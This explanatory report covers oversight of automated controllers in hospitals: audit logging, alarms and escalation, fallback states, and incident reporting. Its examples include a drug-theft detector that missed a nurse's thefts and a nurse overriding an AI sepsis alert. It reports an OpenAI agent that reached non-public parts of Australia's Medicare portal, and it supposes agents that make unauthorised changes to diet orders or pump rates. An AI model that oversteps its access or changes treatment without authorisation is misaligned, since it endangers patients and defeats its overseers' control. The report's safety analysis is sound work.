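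Notes written late can give the wrong time for an event even when the clocks are accurate. *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* (Kirkendall, Ni and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the time something happened from the time staff filed the entry. If the night nurse writes up the vomiting at 7:40, she may remember it as 7:00 or 7:05. The pump's increase came at 7:04, so whether it appears authorised depends on which time she enters. The record should keep both the event time and the filing time, so that an investigator knows the event time is an estimate. *Uncovering Discrepancies in IV Vancomycin Infusion Records* compared 1,858 antibiotic infusions at one US hospital and found that 19.1 per cent of start times in the patient record differed from the pump's by more than ten minutes.

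### Comparing what staff ordered with what the patient received

A device sounds an alarm only when it crosses a limit programmed into it. The overnight pump had a ceiling of 120, so a rate of 104 did not trigger an alarm. A hospital can find changes that stay within the limits by routinely comparing its devices' logs with the orders and protocols. Software matches each log entry to the order in force at that time and lists the differences, and a person then checks them.

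The comparison has to cover more than daily totals. If the patient had not vomited again, the overnight pump would have delivered exactly 1,500 mL by 8 a.m., as ordered, so only an hourly comparison with the protocol would have exposed the excessive rate. The software also needs earlier versions of each order, in case an AI agent has edited the current one.

The software would compare a room's pressure and airflow with the approved range. A check the next morning would have found the four hours of reversed airflow in the transplant patient's room more than a week before the infection appeared, and doctors could have watched the patient more closely.

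Russell, Triscari and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Computerized Order Entry to Pharmacy Interface on Order-Infusion Pump Discrepancies*, made this kind of comparison by hand in a children's intensive care unit. One observer read the bedside pumps while another read the orders. In 2010, the pump and the order differed in 46 of 152 observations of intravenous fluids, including parenteral nutrition. In seven of those 46, about 5 per cent of all observations, the fluid was running without a matching order, which the researchers called an "unauthorized fluid". Their category is wider than the definition used here because it can include a fluid that a doctor ordered aloud but had not yet entered.

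The figures had improved since 2007, when 97 of 231 fluid observations differed from the orders. For parenteral nutrition, the share that differed fell from 50 to 18 per cent. The hospital had linked its ordering and pharmacy software since then, but Russell and colleagues thought the improvement in nutrition came mainly from pharmacists and dietitians joining the doctors' rounds. Agreeing on a mixture before ordering it meant fewer revised orders, which left fewer chances for the pump and the order to differ.

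Ni and colleagues used an algorithm to line up the records, which two doctors and a research coordinator then reviewed. Among 4,524 pump records for parenteral nutrition, 105 differed from the order. Across all nine infusions in the study, the team found 308 stretches of treatment with a difference. Nearly two-thirds of these (197) appeared only in the pump data, so a reviewer who read only what nurses had charted would have missed them. However, the team used only the entries that recorded a pump starting or restarting, so a similar comparison could miss a controller that changes the rate while the pump is running.

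Staff had programmed the pumps in both studies, so neither measures how often software makes unauthorised changes. They do suggest how much work comparing doses with records would create. *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit*, a 2026 study of 11 continuous drug infusions, found that the doses at the bedside matched the record of drugs given only 31.4 per cent of the time on average. Of the 199 mismatches, 175 were missing entries and 24 were different doses, so someone looking for unauthorised changes would spend most of their time on incomplete records.

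Tube feeding has similar problems. In 2016, Musillo and colleagues compared charted volumes with those on the pumps. Staff had under-recorded 14 per cent of the volumes and over-recorded 26 per cent. These results are reproduced on IVTeam, a website about infusion therapy.

A pump's log may not match what the patient received. In *Delivered volumes of enteral nutrition exceed prescribed volumes*, patients received an average of 12 per cent more feed than ordered for the time observed, mainly because the pumps were inaccurate. A pump with that error could log 1,500 mL while delivering 1,680 mL. To detect the difference, staff would have to weigh the feed container or measure what was left in it.

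The software also needs a sensible threshold for flagging shortfalls. *Safety and efficacy of volume-based feeding in critically ill, mechanically ventilated adults* reports that patients on ordinary rate-based orders received a median of 87.4 per cent of their prescribed feed. A rule that flagged every shortfall above 10 per cent would flag at least half of those patients. Many of the causes are routine. *Interruptions in nutritional therapy in children with chronic diseases* lists vomiting, scans, and taking a child off a ventilator among the reasons. A hospital could ask staff to choose a reason for each pause and review only the unexplained pauses. It could still flag every rate above the authorised ceiling, however small the excess.

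### What the law requires hospitals to log

The main American rule on audit trails, 45 CFR 164.312(b), is part of the security regulations under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. It requires hospitals to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in information systems that contain or use electronic health information about identifiable patients. This covers the patient record, and it can cover a pump system that stores patients' names or numbers.

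The HIPAA Security Rule does not list what each log entry must contain. A hospital could record every login but not the sensor reading that led a controller to change a rate. The rule also requires hospitals to keep certain security documents for six years, but it is unclear whether these include activity logs. A building management system that identifies rooms but not patients will usually be outside the rule.

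MD PnP quotes a separate federal rule from 2012 that requires dates and times in electronic health records to come from a clock synchronised over a network. The rule is a certification standard for record software, so a pump can still send the wrong time to a record system that complies.

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring a record of what a controller did. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system in use and follow its performance after sale. The Act lists minimum log contents in detail only for certain systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. It does not specifically require a system that adjusts feeding to log the old value, the new value or the order that allowed the change.

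Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require makers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless another law says otherwise. Under the EU's new product liability directive, a patient has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months may therefore destroy evidence before the patient sues.

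The AI Act's record-keeping duties, like its oversight duties, will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and even then they are unlikely to cover the overnight pump or a ventilation controller. So neither HIPAA nor the AI Act is likely to require a hospital to keep the airflow readings from the transplant patient's room. The hospital would have to write that requirement into its own policy and its contract with the company that runs the building's software.

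### The software that missed missing drugs

Hospitals already use software to look for stolen drugs by comparing what electronic drug cabinets dispensed with what staff recorded giving to patients. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* describes a case at Erlanger Baroness, the largest hospital in Chattanooga. The hospital used an AI program of this kind called Sentri7.

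According to an order by the Tennessee Board of Nursing, a nurse anaesthetist admitted that he began taking leftover fentanyl, a powerful painkiller, in March 2025. He took it once or twice a week at first and daily by June. The Sentri7 software raised no alarm. His colleagues discovered the problem around 30 June, when they saw him slurring his words and swaying with his eyes closed. The hospital then audited four months of his records and found about five instances of missing drugs that the software had not flagged, as well as other inconsistencies that it should have flagged.

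Nobody has publicly established why. The board said in its order that Sentri7 was in an "initial learning phase" at the hospital. Speaking generally, Kristy Drollinger, an executive at the maker, Wolters Kluwer, told reporters that the software has no such phase, because the company trains it on 9 to 12 months of a new hospital's past data. A company spokesman would not discuss Erlanger but said the company remained "confident in our software". The hospital declined to comment.

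Terri Vidals, founder of the drug-security firm Rxpert Solutions, suspected user error because detecting this kind of theft is one of the software's most basic tasks. Jacob Smith, who runs drug security at Johns Hopkins Medicine, said that in his experience such programs work less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and chart drugs differently.

A shared cause, such as a wrong setting or a kind of record that the software could not interpret, is a much more likely explanation than bad luck. If the software had an independent 80 per cent chance of catching each of the five instances, it would miss all five only about once in 3,000 times. The nurse's account also implies dozens of thefts. Some may have been impossible to find by comparing records, because a nurse can keep leftover fentanyl and record it as thrown away, which leaves no contradiction.

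CBS News reports that in an earlier study, in 2022, researchers ran the software on two years of data from ten hospitals. It identified all 22 nurses already known to have stolen drugs, some of them a year and a half sooner than people had. The lead researcher worked for the company that then owned the software. A more basic limitation is that other methods had already caught all 22, so the study could not measure how often the software missed thefts that those methods had also missed.

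Erlanger is one hospital, and Sentri7 is designed to detect thefts by people, not changes made by controllers. Still, the case gives hospitals a reason not to treat a lack of alerts from auditing software as proof that nothing is wrong. The software is more likely to miss a problem when it relies on the same data as the controller. If both use readings from a loose probe in an incubator, both will treat the air temperature as the baby's.

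A hospital can measure what its auditing software misses by planting false discrepancies in a copy of the records, much as Wu and colleagues did when they tested ClinGuard. Staff should also check a random sample of the records the software did not flag. If a pharmacist checks 60 unflagged pump-days by hand and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent, so the checks have to continue.

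Hospitals would learn faster if they shared their findings, but CBS News reports that they are not required to tell anyone when this kind of software malfunctions. According to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026), the American patient-safety organisation ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026. This gives hospitals somewhere to report a failure like the one at Erlanger, if they notice it and choose to do so.

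## Alarms, escalation and safe fallback

Comparing logs with orders can reveal an unauthorised change the next morning, but the patient on the overnight feed vomited at 4 a.m., two hours after the pump restarted. To prevent the injury, someone with the authority to correct the new rate had to learn of it within those two hours. In hospitals, escalation means passing a problem to someone with the authority and time to act on it.

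### From alarm to correction

An escalation path specifies who responds to an alarm, how long they have, and who takes over if they don't respond in time. The table gives one path for the overnight feed and another for the transplant patient's room, where the ventilation system cut the supply of air at 2 a.m. The times are examples, and a hospital would set its own based on how quickly each patient could come to harm.

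| Step | Overnight feed | Transplant patient's room |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Rate above the protocol's ceiling of 90 mL an hour for one minute | Air flowing in from the corridor for two minutes |
| Named responder | The bedside nurse | The on-call facilities engineer for the airflow, and the ward nurse for the patient |
| Time limit | 5 minutes to stop or correct the feed | 5 minutes to acknowledge the alarm, 15 to restore the airflow |
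| Next person | The charge nurse, then the on-call physician | The engineering manager for the airflow, and the on-call physician for the patient |
| Authority to stop the controller | Any nurse may stop the pump; only a physician or authorised dietitian may order a new rate | The engineer may cancel the setback and restore full airflow, but may not shut down the fans without the ward's agreement |
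| Review | A technician and the dietitian find the cause before anyone turns catch-up feeding back on | The engineer and the infection control officer check every room with the same setting |
| Report | The hospital's incident system by the end of the shift, then the maker or regulator where required | The hospital's incident system by the end of the shift, and the patient's record |

The time limits add up. If the alarm takes one minute, the nurse does not respond within her five minutes, and the charge nurse needs another five to reach the pump and one to stop it, the feed runs for 12 minutes at 104 mL an hour. The patient receives about 21 mL in that time, compared with 208 mL in the two hours before the patient vomited. The alarm system should escalate the alarm automatically when a time limit expires, because a nurse busy with another emergency may be unable to call anyone.

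### A nurse at the bedside and an engineer at night

The nurse can see the patient, so she can stop the pump within seconds and check whether the patient has inhaled any feed, without first working out why the software set the rate to 104. But she cannot order a new rate, so her escalation path must quickly reach someone who can.

The engineer may be at home, and his screen does not show patients, so an alarm that gives only a room number may look no more urgent than one from a warm office. The alarm should show that the room is protective and occupied, which it can do without naming the patient. The engineer also needs remote access and permission to cancel the setback. If only the contractor has the password, a 15-minute limit is unrealistic.

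In the earlier example, the room drew in 200 cubic metres of corridor air an hour, or 800 over four hours. The total would have been 50 cubic metres if an engineer had restored the airflow within 15 minutes, or 200 if the engineer had to drive in and took an hour.

While the engineer works on the airflow, only the ward staff can protect the patient. The nurse can keep the door shut, call the physician and prepare to move the patient to another protective room. The escalation path gives the engineer and the nurse separate tasks because two people who receive the same alarm may each assume the other is dealing with it.

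### Alarm fatigue

Staff who hear many false alarms may respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. *AI enters the exam room* (Scientific American, February 2026) reports an estimate by Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false positives. Hospital policy required bedside staff to check every alert, which took nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. The estimate is one nurse's impression rather than a count, and Kaiser Permanente said it rigorously tests its monitoring tools.

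Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose software checks patients for feeding intolerance 10,000 times and the problem is present in 50 of those checks. If the software detects 96 per cent of real problems and wrongly raises an alarm in 4 per cent of the other checks, it produces 48 correct alarms and 398 false ones. Only about one alarm in nine is real, so a nurse who has answered several false alarms has some reason to doubt the next one.

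Vague alarms waste time even when a patient's vital signs have changed. UC Davis Health in California tried the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told Scientific American that its alerts reported changes in vital signs without specifics. The hospital decided not to adopt the device because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

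Alarms about a controller can be more precise, since the pump already stores the old rate, the new rate and the ceiling. If the alarm reads "Rate rose from 62.5 to 104, ceiling 90", a nurse knows what to check. Routine actions within the authorised range, such as smART+ inflating its balloon, can go into the log without an alarm.

Under IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment, manufacturers rank each alarm as high, medium or low priority according to how serious the harm could be if nobody responds and how soon it could happen. Lights and sounds differ by priority so that staff can tell an emergency from a minor fault. By this logic, an incubator that is overheating a baby needs a high-priority alarm, while a feed that will fall 5 per cent short of the day's target can have a low-priority one.

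The standard is harder to apply to the transplant patient's room. It covers medical equipment, not building management systems, so a hospital would have to adopt the ranking voluntarily. The infection also appeared ten days after the airflow reversed, so a hospital that ranked the alarm by when the patient would fall ill might give it too low a priority. The hospital should instead rank it by how long staff have to prevent exposure, which is only minutes.

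### Adam Hart's refusal

Even when an alarm is correct, a nurse may need to disagree with instructions from the system or a colleague. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for possible sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

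Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. According to Scientific American, a physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding much fluid. *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, an earlier article in Indianapolis Business Journal, reports that the patient received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician stepped in. The accounts could both be true, and in both the physician changed the treatment.

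The hospital would not comment on the case, so the public record depends largely on Hart's account. Nobody can know whether the full dose would have injured the patient. But Hart based his objection on a relevant fact he could see at the bedside, and the first person he raised it with relied on the alert instead.

Hart's refusal kept the fluids from starting, but getting the patient a different treatment took a physician, who happened to be within earshot. On a night shift with the physician on another floor, the argument might have gone on while the patient's blood pressure stayed low. A right to refuse should therefore include a direct way to reach a named physician, with a time limit of a few minutes and no need for the charge nurse's consent.

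Nurses also need to know that the hospital will not punish them for using it. National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, has campaigned to protect nurses from discipline when they disregard automated advice, the Indianapolis Business Journal reports. Because sepsis can kill quickly, a mistaken refusal could be as harmful as a mistaken alert. That is a good reason to have a physician decide within minutes, but not to make the nurse follow an order she believes is dangerous in the meantime.

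Refusal is harder when a controller acts by itself. Hart could prevent the treatment by not starting it, but a nurse beside an automatic pump has to interrupt treatment that is already running. To exercise her right to refuse, she needs a stop button and permission to use it.

### When switching off is dangerous

Stopping a controller can injure a patient who depends on it, so the hospital must decide beforehand what the device will do next. A device's fallback state is the settings it adopts when its controller stops or can no longer be trusted. According to the consultancy RegDesk, the FDA's guidance uses a narrower equivalent, fallback mode, for the state a closed-loop device enters when it "stops operating due to the detection of a fault". An incubator that fails to detect a loose probe would not enter this mode, so staff must also be able to select the fallback state by hand.

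When a tube feed stops and the insulin continues, the patient needs another source of carbohydrate, which would have to supply 7.5 g an hour in the earlier example. A 10 per cent glucose solution contains 10 g per 100 mL, so 75 mL an hour into a vein would be enough. A suitable fallback is an order, written before the feed starts, for the nurse to check the patient's glucose at once, reduce the insulin to a stated rate and start the glucose solution if the feed stays off beyond a set time. The physician has to choose the figures for each patient, because someone with type 1 diabetes still needs some insulin, and 75 mL an hour may be too much fluid for someone with failing kidneys, like the woman Hart treated.

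If an incubator's probe comes loose, the incubator should sound an alarm and switch to air mode at a temperature that a clinician has approved for that baby. It should keep heating, because a premature baby cools quickly. In the earlier example, 33 °C had kept the baby's skin at 36.5 °C, so 33 °C would be a reasonable choice until a nurse reattaches the probe and checks the baby with a separate thermometer. The incubator should not hold the latest air temperature, because if the probe came off half an hour ago, the air may already be close to 36.5 °C and the baby would continue to overheat. Staff also need another warm incubator ready in case the heater fails.

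For an isolation room, the fallback depends on which way the air must flow. If only the energy-saving software has failed, the ventilation should return to full airflow at fixed settings tested for that room. If the supply fan fails in a room that must keep corridor air out, such as the transplant patient's, the system should stop the exhaust as well. That room received 600 cubic metres of air an hour and lost 500 through the exhaust, so with only the exhaust running it would draw in 500 an hour from the corridor. Stopping the exhaust ends most of this inward flow while staff keep the door closed and arrange to move the patient.

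A room for a patient with tuberculosis needs the reverse. If its supply fan fails, the exhaust should keep running to pull air inwards. If its exhaust fan fails, the supply should stop, or it will push the patient's germs into the corridor. Engineers therefore cannot use one fallback for every isolation room, and they must update a room's fallback whenever the hospital changes the room from one use to the other.

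### Insulin loops that lost their connection

Some of the best evidence on interrupted control comes from people using insulin systems at home. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* (Thabit, Elleri and colleagues, 2015) pooled two randomised trials with 24 adults and 16 adolescents with type 1 diabetes. Each participant spent three or four weeks with an algorithm controlling their insulin overnight, and an equal period using the same kind of pump and glucose sensor without automatic control.

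The algorithm worked well on average. Overnight glucose was between 3.9 and 8.0 mmol/L for 59.2 per cent of the time with the closed loop and 40.7 per cent without it. The median time below 3.9 mmol/L also fell, from 2.9 to 1.9 per cent.

Two adults had severe low glucose during the closed-loop period. Both had a history of not noticing when their glucose was low. In each case the loop was not operating, because the wireless connection to the pump had failed an hour earlier. Before the connection failed, the algorithm had suspended insulin because it predicted low glucose.

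Thabit and colleagues think that, besides the lost connection, extra physical activity during the day probably contributed to one episode and user error to the other. In the second case, the participant had received too much insulin while changing the pump's infusion set during the night. Both people recovered fully.

A working loop might not have prevented either episode, since it could withhold insulin but not give sugar. The fallback for such a system therefore has to include a person who can give sugar. It also has to account for what the controller was doing when it failed. A pump that automatically returns to its usual rate after losing its connection may restart insulin that the algorithm had stopped for good reason. A safer design would keep the insulin suspended for a limited time and sound an alarm loud enough to wake someone.

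The loop was interrupted about once every five nights, and more than 60 per cent of interruptions came from lost pump connections or missing sensor readings. Participants used the loop on 856 nights, which implies about 170 interruptions, nearly all without a severe episode. At the same rate, a hospital with 20 patients on closed-loop insulin would have about four interruptions a night. The equipment dates from 2012 and 2013, and newer connections may be more reliable. Hospital patients have nurses nearby, whereas these participants were at home without remote monitoring and had to phone a support line themselves.

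### How blood pressure controllers fail

Controllers for drugs that raise blood pressure must also handle lost signals, and a patient's pressure can drop within minutes if the drug stops. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) groups these controllers' failures into faults in sensors, algorithms and connections between devices.

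Sensors can fail often. In one early trial during caesarean deliveries, staff had to interrupt the system in 7 of 60 patients, mostly because shivering disturbed the blood pressure cuff. Finger sensors give continuous readings but become less reliable when blood vessels in the hand tighten, which these drugs can cause. The controller may therefore lose good data when accurate readings are most important.

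An algorithm can make a sensor problem worse. A later system for caesarean deliveries adjusted the speed of each dose according to whether the pressure was rising or falling. Its typical error was 13.1 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for the simpler version. Felippe and colleagues suggest that the extra rule reacted to noise in the readings and overshot.

The integral term in a proportional–integral controller, which adds up past errors, creates another risk. If the last reading before the signal fails is 5 mmHg below target and the controller keeps using it for six minutes, the total grows by 30 mmHg-minutes, even if the patient's pressure returned to normal after the first minute. When the signal comes back, the controller may give too much drug until the total falls again. Engineers can prevent this by freezing the total whenever the reading is missing.

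Connection failures may be harder to notice because the sensor and algorithm both appear to work. Two studies in the review documented failed communication between the controller and the pump, so a new dose could arrive late or not at all. Remedies include having the pump confirm every command and having each device regularly signal that it is still connected. If those signals stop, the system enters its fallback state and calls a clinician. Keeping the pump at its last dose can be reasonable for a very short gap but becomes dangerous if the gap continues, so the fallback needs a time limit.

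The review also lists alarm fatigue among the reasons clinicians may intervene too late. It is a narrative review without a formal assessment of bias, and it is better at identifying types of failure than at measuring how often they happen. Felippe and colleagues say that studies often describe but do not measure alarm handling and the time clinicians take to assume control. A hospital can collect this data by recording when each alarm sounded, when someone responded and why they overrode the controller.

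### Reporting events outside the hospital

Once the patient is safe, a report can warn other hospitals with the same equipment. Under US medical device reporting rules (21 CFR Part 803), a hospital has ten working days to tell both the FDA and the maker about a death that a device may have caused or contributed to. It reports a serious injury to the maker, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who the maker is. Makers generally have 30 calendar days to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again.

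The pneumonia after the overnight feed could well count as a serious injury. The contractor's mistake would not remove the duty to report, because the rules cover user error and poor design as well as broken parts. But if a nurse had seen the rate of 104 at 2:10 a.m. and stopped the pump in time, the hospital would not have had to report anything, and the maker might not have had to either, since its pump worked as intended. Other hospitals could then keep the same default ceiling until a patient was injured.

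Software that is not a medical device usually falls outside these rules. If a building management system reverses the airflow in a transplant patient's room, the hospital has no device event to report, even if the patient dies. An agent that edits a diet order may create a similar gap, because the pump correctly follows the order it receives and the agent may not be a regulated device. Hospitals can still report such events voluntarily, for example to ECRI's network.

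The Hart case became public through the press. The AI Incident Database, an open register, created an entry four days after the magazine article appeared. A Japanese version of the entry, *インシデント 1374* (2026), gives the article's publication date as the incident date because the event happened "a few years" earlier and its real date was unknown. The entry also lists the alert's developer as unknown, so other hospitals could not use it to check whether they had the same software.

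### The delay before OpenAI's email

A hospital may depend on a supplier to tell it that something has gone wrong. In June 2026, OpenAI's agent gained access to non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI notified the agency 84 days later, on 10 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI detected the incident on 11 August. The company therefore took about 54 days to notice the access and another 30 to tell the agency.

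According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts". A hurried notice may contain mistakes, but a month of checking delayed this warning without making it fully accurate. OpenAI later contradicted what it had written about credentials in its email.

A contract can require an early notice followed by corrections. For software that can change treatment, the supplier might have to phone the hospital within one hour of suspecting an unauthorised change, send a written account within 24 hours and update it as the investigation continues. The deadline should run from the first suspicion, because a supplier that only has to report confirmed incidents can delay its report by delaying confirmation. Such a clause could have removed nearly all of the 30 days but would not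 have shortened the first 54, so the contract also has to specify how often the supplier reviews its software's activity.

Faster notice seems feasible. Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI's chief strategy officer, the company now monitors its models in real time during tests and told the government of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. This is the company's own account, but hospitals could cite the 48-hour figure in negotiations.

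A hospital's contracts bind only its own suppliers, and the Medicare agent arrived through a public website. Only legislation can impose a deadline on a company that has no agreement with the hospital. Australia's planned reporting duty would have a time limit, and companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The length of the reporting period was still unclear in November.

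The notice also has to reach someone who can act. OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public and called the matter a "security vulnerability". Information Age reports that staff at Services Australia first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. A hospital should therefore give its suppliers a phone number that someone answers at all hours, connect it to the same escalation path as its own alarms, and test it at night and at weekends.
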